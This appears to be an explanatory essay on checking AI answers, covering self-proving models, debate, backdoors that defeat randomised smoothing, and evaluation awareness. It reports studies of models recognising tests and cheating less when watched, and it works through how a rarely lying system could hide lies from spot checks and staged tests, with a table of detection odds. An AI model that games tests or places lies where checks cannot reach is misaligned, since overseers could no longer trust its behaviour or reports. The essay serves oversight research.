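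Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find greatest common divisors and prove its answers to a verifier. They call such models self-proving. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that a fixed verifier checks each answer when the model gives it. Training affects only how often the model produces a valid proof. Whether a false answer can pass depends on the verifier, so a model that lies on one question in a million gains nothing from choosing which one.

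*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and it studies trained verifiers instead. A trained verifier may be right on average and still have blind spots where a dishonest prover could place its lies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore asks whether each guarantee covers every strategy the prover might use or only the average error over a set of tasks. Its model of a fallible human verifier puts separate bounds on the risk of accepting a false claim and the risk of failing to verify a true one.

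### Debate between AI systems

In debate, proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in 2018, a second AI system looks for the lie. Suppose one system claims that a million numbers add up to a certain total, which the judge has no time to check. The system must then state the totals of the first and second halves. If the overall total is false but the two halves add up to it, at least one of them is also false, and the opponent points to it. The first system then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single number remains, which the judge can look up. A competent opponent will therefore expose the lie wherever the first system puts it.

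This fails if the systems collude or if the opponent can't find the false half. In an argument with many linked claims, the opponent may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to locate the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this problem. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to identify a false one. The prover then challenges one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

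The paper proves that an honest prover can always win if it can break its claim into solvable parts in a stable way, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as its opponent. The method rejects unstable arguments even when their conclusions are true, because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Some false arguments may still win, since the guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average.

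In 2024 Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler form of debate, in which language models argued over questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88 percent of the questions correctly after the debates, compared with 60 percent without them. In every debate one model argued for a wrong answer it had been assigned, so the experiment measured how well debate works in general, but not how well it exposes a system that lies rarely and chooses when to lie.

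### Why most questions cannot hide

Self-correction requires turning the question that matters into random questions whose answers still determine the original answer. This works for linear functions and polynomials, but not for a question such as "Is this contract safe to sign?" No one can add a random contract to the real one and later subtract its effect from the answer.

Rewording the question is a poor substitute. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a weakness of randomised smoothing, which asks a model about many slightly altered versions of an input and combines the answers. Smoothing has worked well against small manipulations of the input, but a planted backdoor can cover all the nearby versions too. Those versions are such a small share of all possible inputs that the model's measured accuracy barely changes. Similarly, a system that misleads someone about a contract can recognise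 the question in 20 different wordings and give the same false answer each time.

Part of an open-ended answer may still be checkable. A report on the contract might include calculations that a program can verify and quotations that a reader can compare with the text. A system that predicts these checks can put its lie in the rest of the report, such as its judgement that an unusual clause is harmless.

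### Tests that a system recognises

For such judgements, an inspector has to rely on spot checks, and the inspection rates that would deter lying work only if the model can't tell a check from real use. When a developer stages artificial cases to see whether a model misbehaves, the model may be able to tell that they are checks.

Suppose half of all high-stakes cases are staged tests, which was the rate needed to deter a lie worth 1,000 when the penalty was also 1,000. Suppose also that the system suspects a test in 96 percent of the staged cases and lies only when it does not suspect one. Its risk of exposure then depends on how often it wrongly suspects a test in real use.

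| Real cases in which the system suspects a test | Share of unsuspected cases that are tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 96% | 50% |

If the system never suspects a test in real use, lying carries only a 4 percent risk, far below the 50 percent needed to deter it. If it is as suspicious in real use as in tests, its suspicion does not help it distinguish the two, and the deterrent is as strong as before.

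On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published evidence that suspicion of this kind has become very common. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

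The figure shows that a developer can't assume this model takes a staged case for a real one. To show that the model can tell the two apart, we would also need to know how often it has the same thought in real use. The model can consider a possibility without believing it, and the figure doesn't show whether the thought changed what the model did.

Other evidence from November 2026 suggests that recognising a test sometimes changes behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

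*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost none of the other tasks built as traps, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. The experiment took only a few days and the post calls its results very tentative, but a model that behaved like this would look more honest in obvious tests than it is.

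In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a different pattern. All six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correctly describing what the test measured improved its results, and an incorrect description made them worse. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Recognising a test therefore doesn't always make a model behave better, but a model that also guesses correctly what the test is for can do well on it without behaving equally well elsewhere.

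More realistic tests would help, but an inspector can avoid the problem by checking real answers, chosen at random after the system has given them. The system then can't know which answers will be checked, just as an adversary that alters a sample can't know which points a later random subsample will include. The inspector still needs an independent way to find out whether an answer is true, and must check it before it can cause irreversible harm. For example, a bank could let an AI system approve payments but hold each large one until a random draw decides whether a person will examine it before the money moves.
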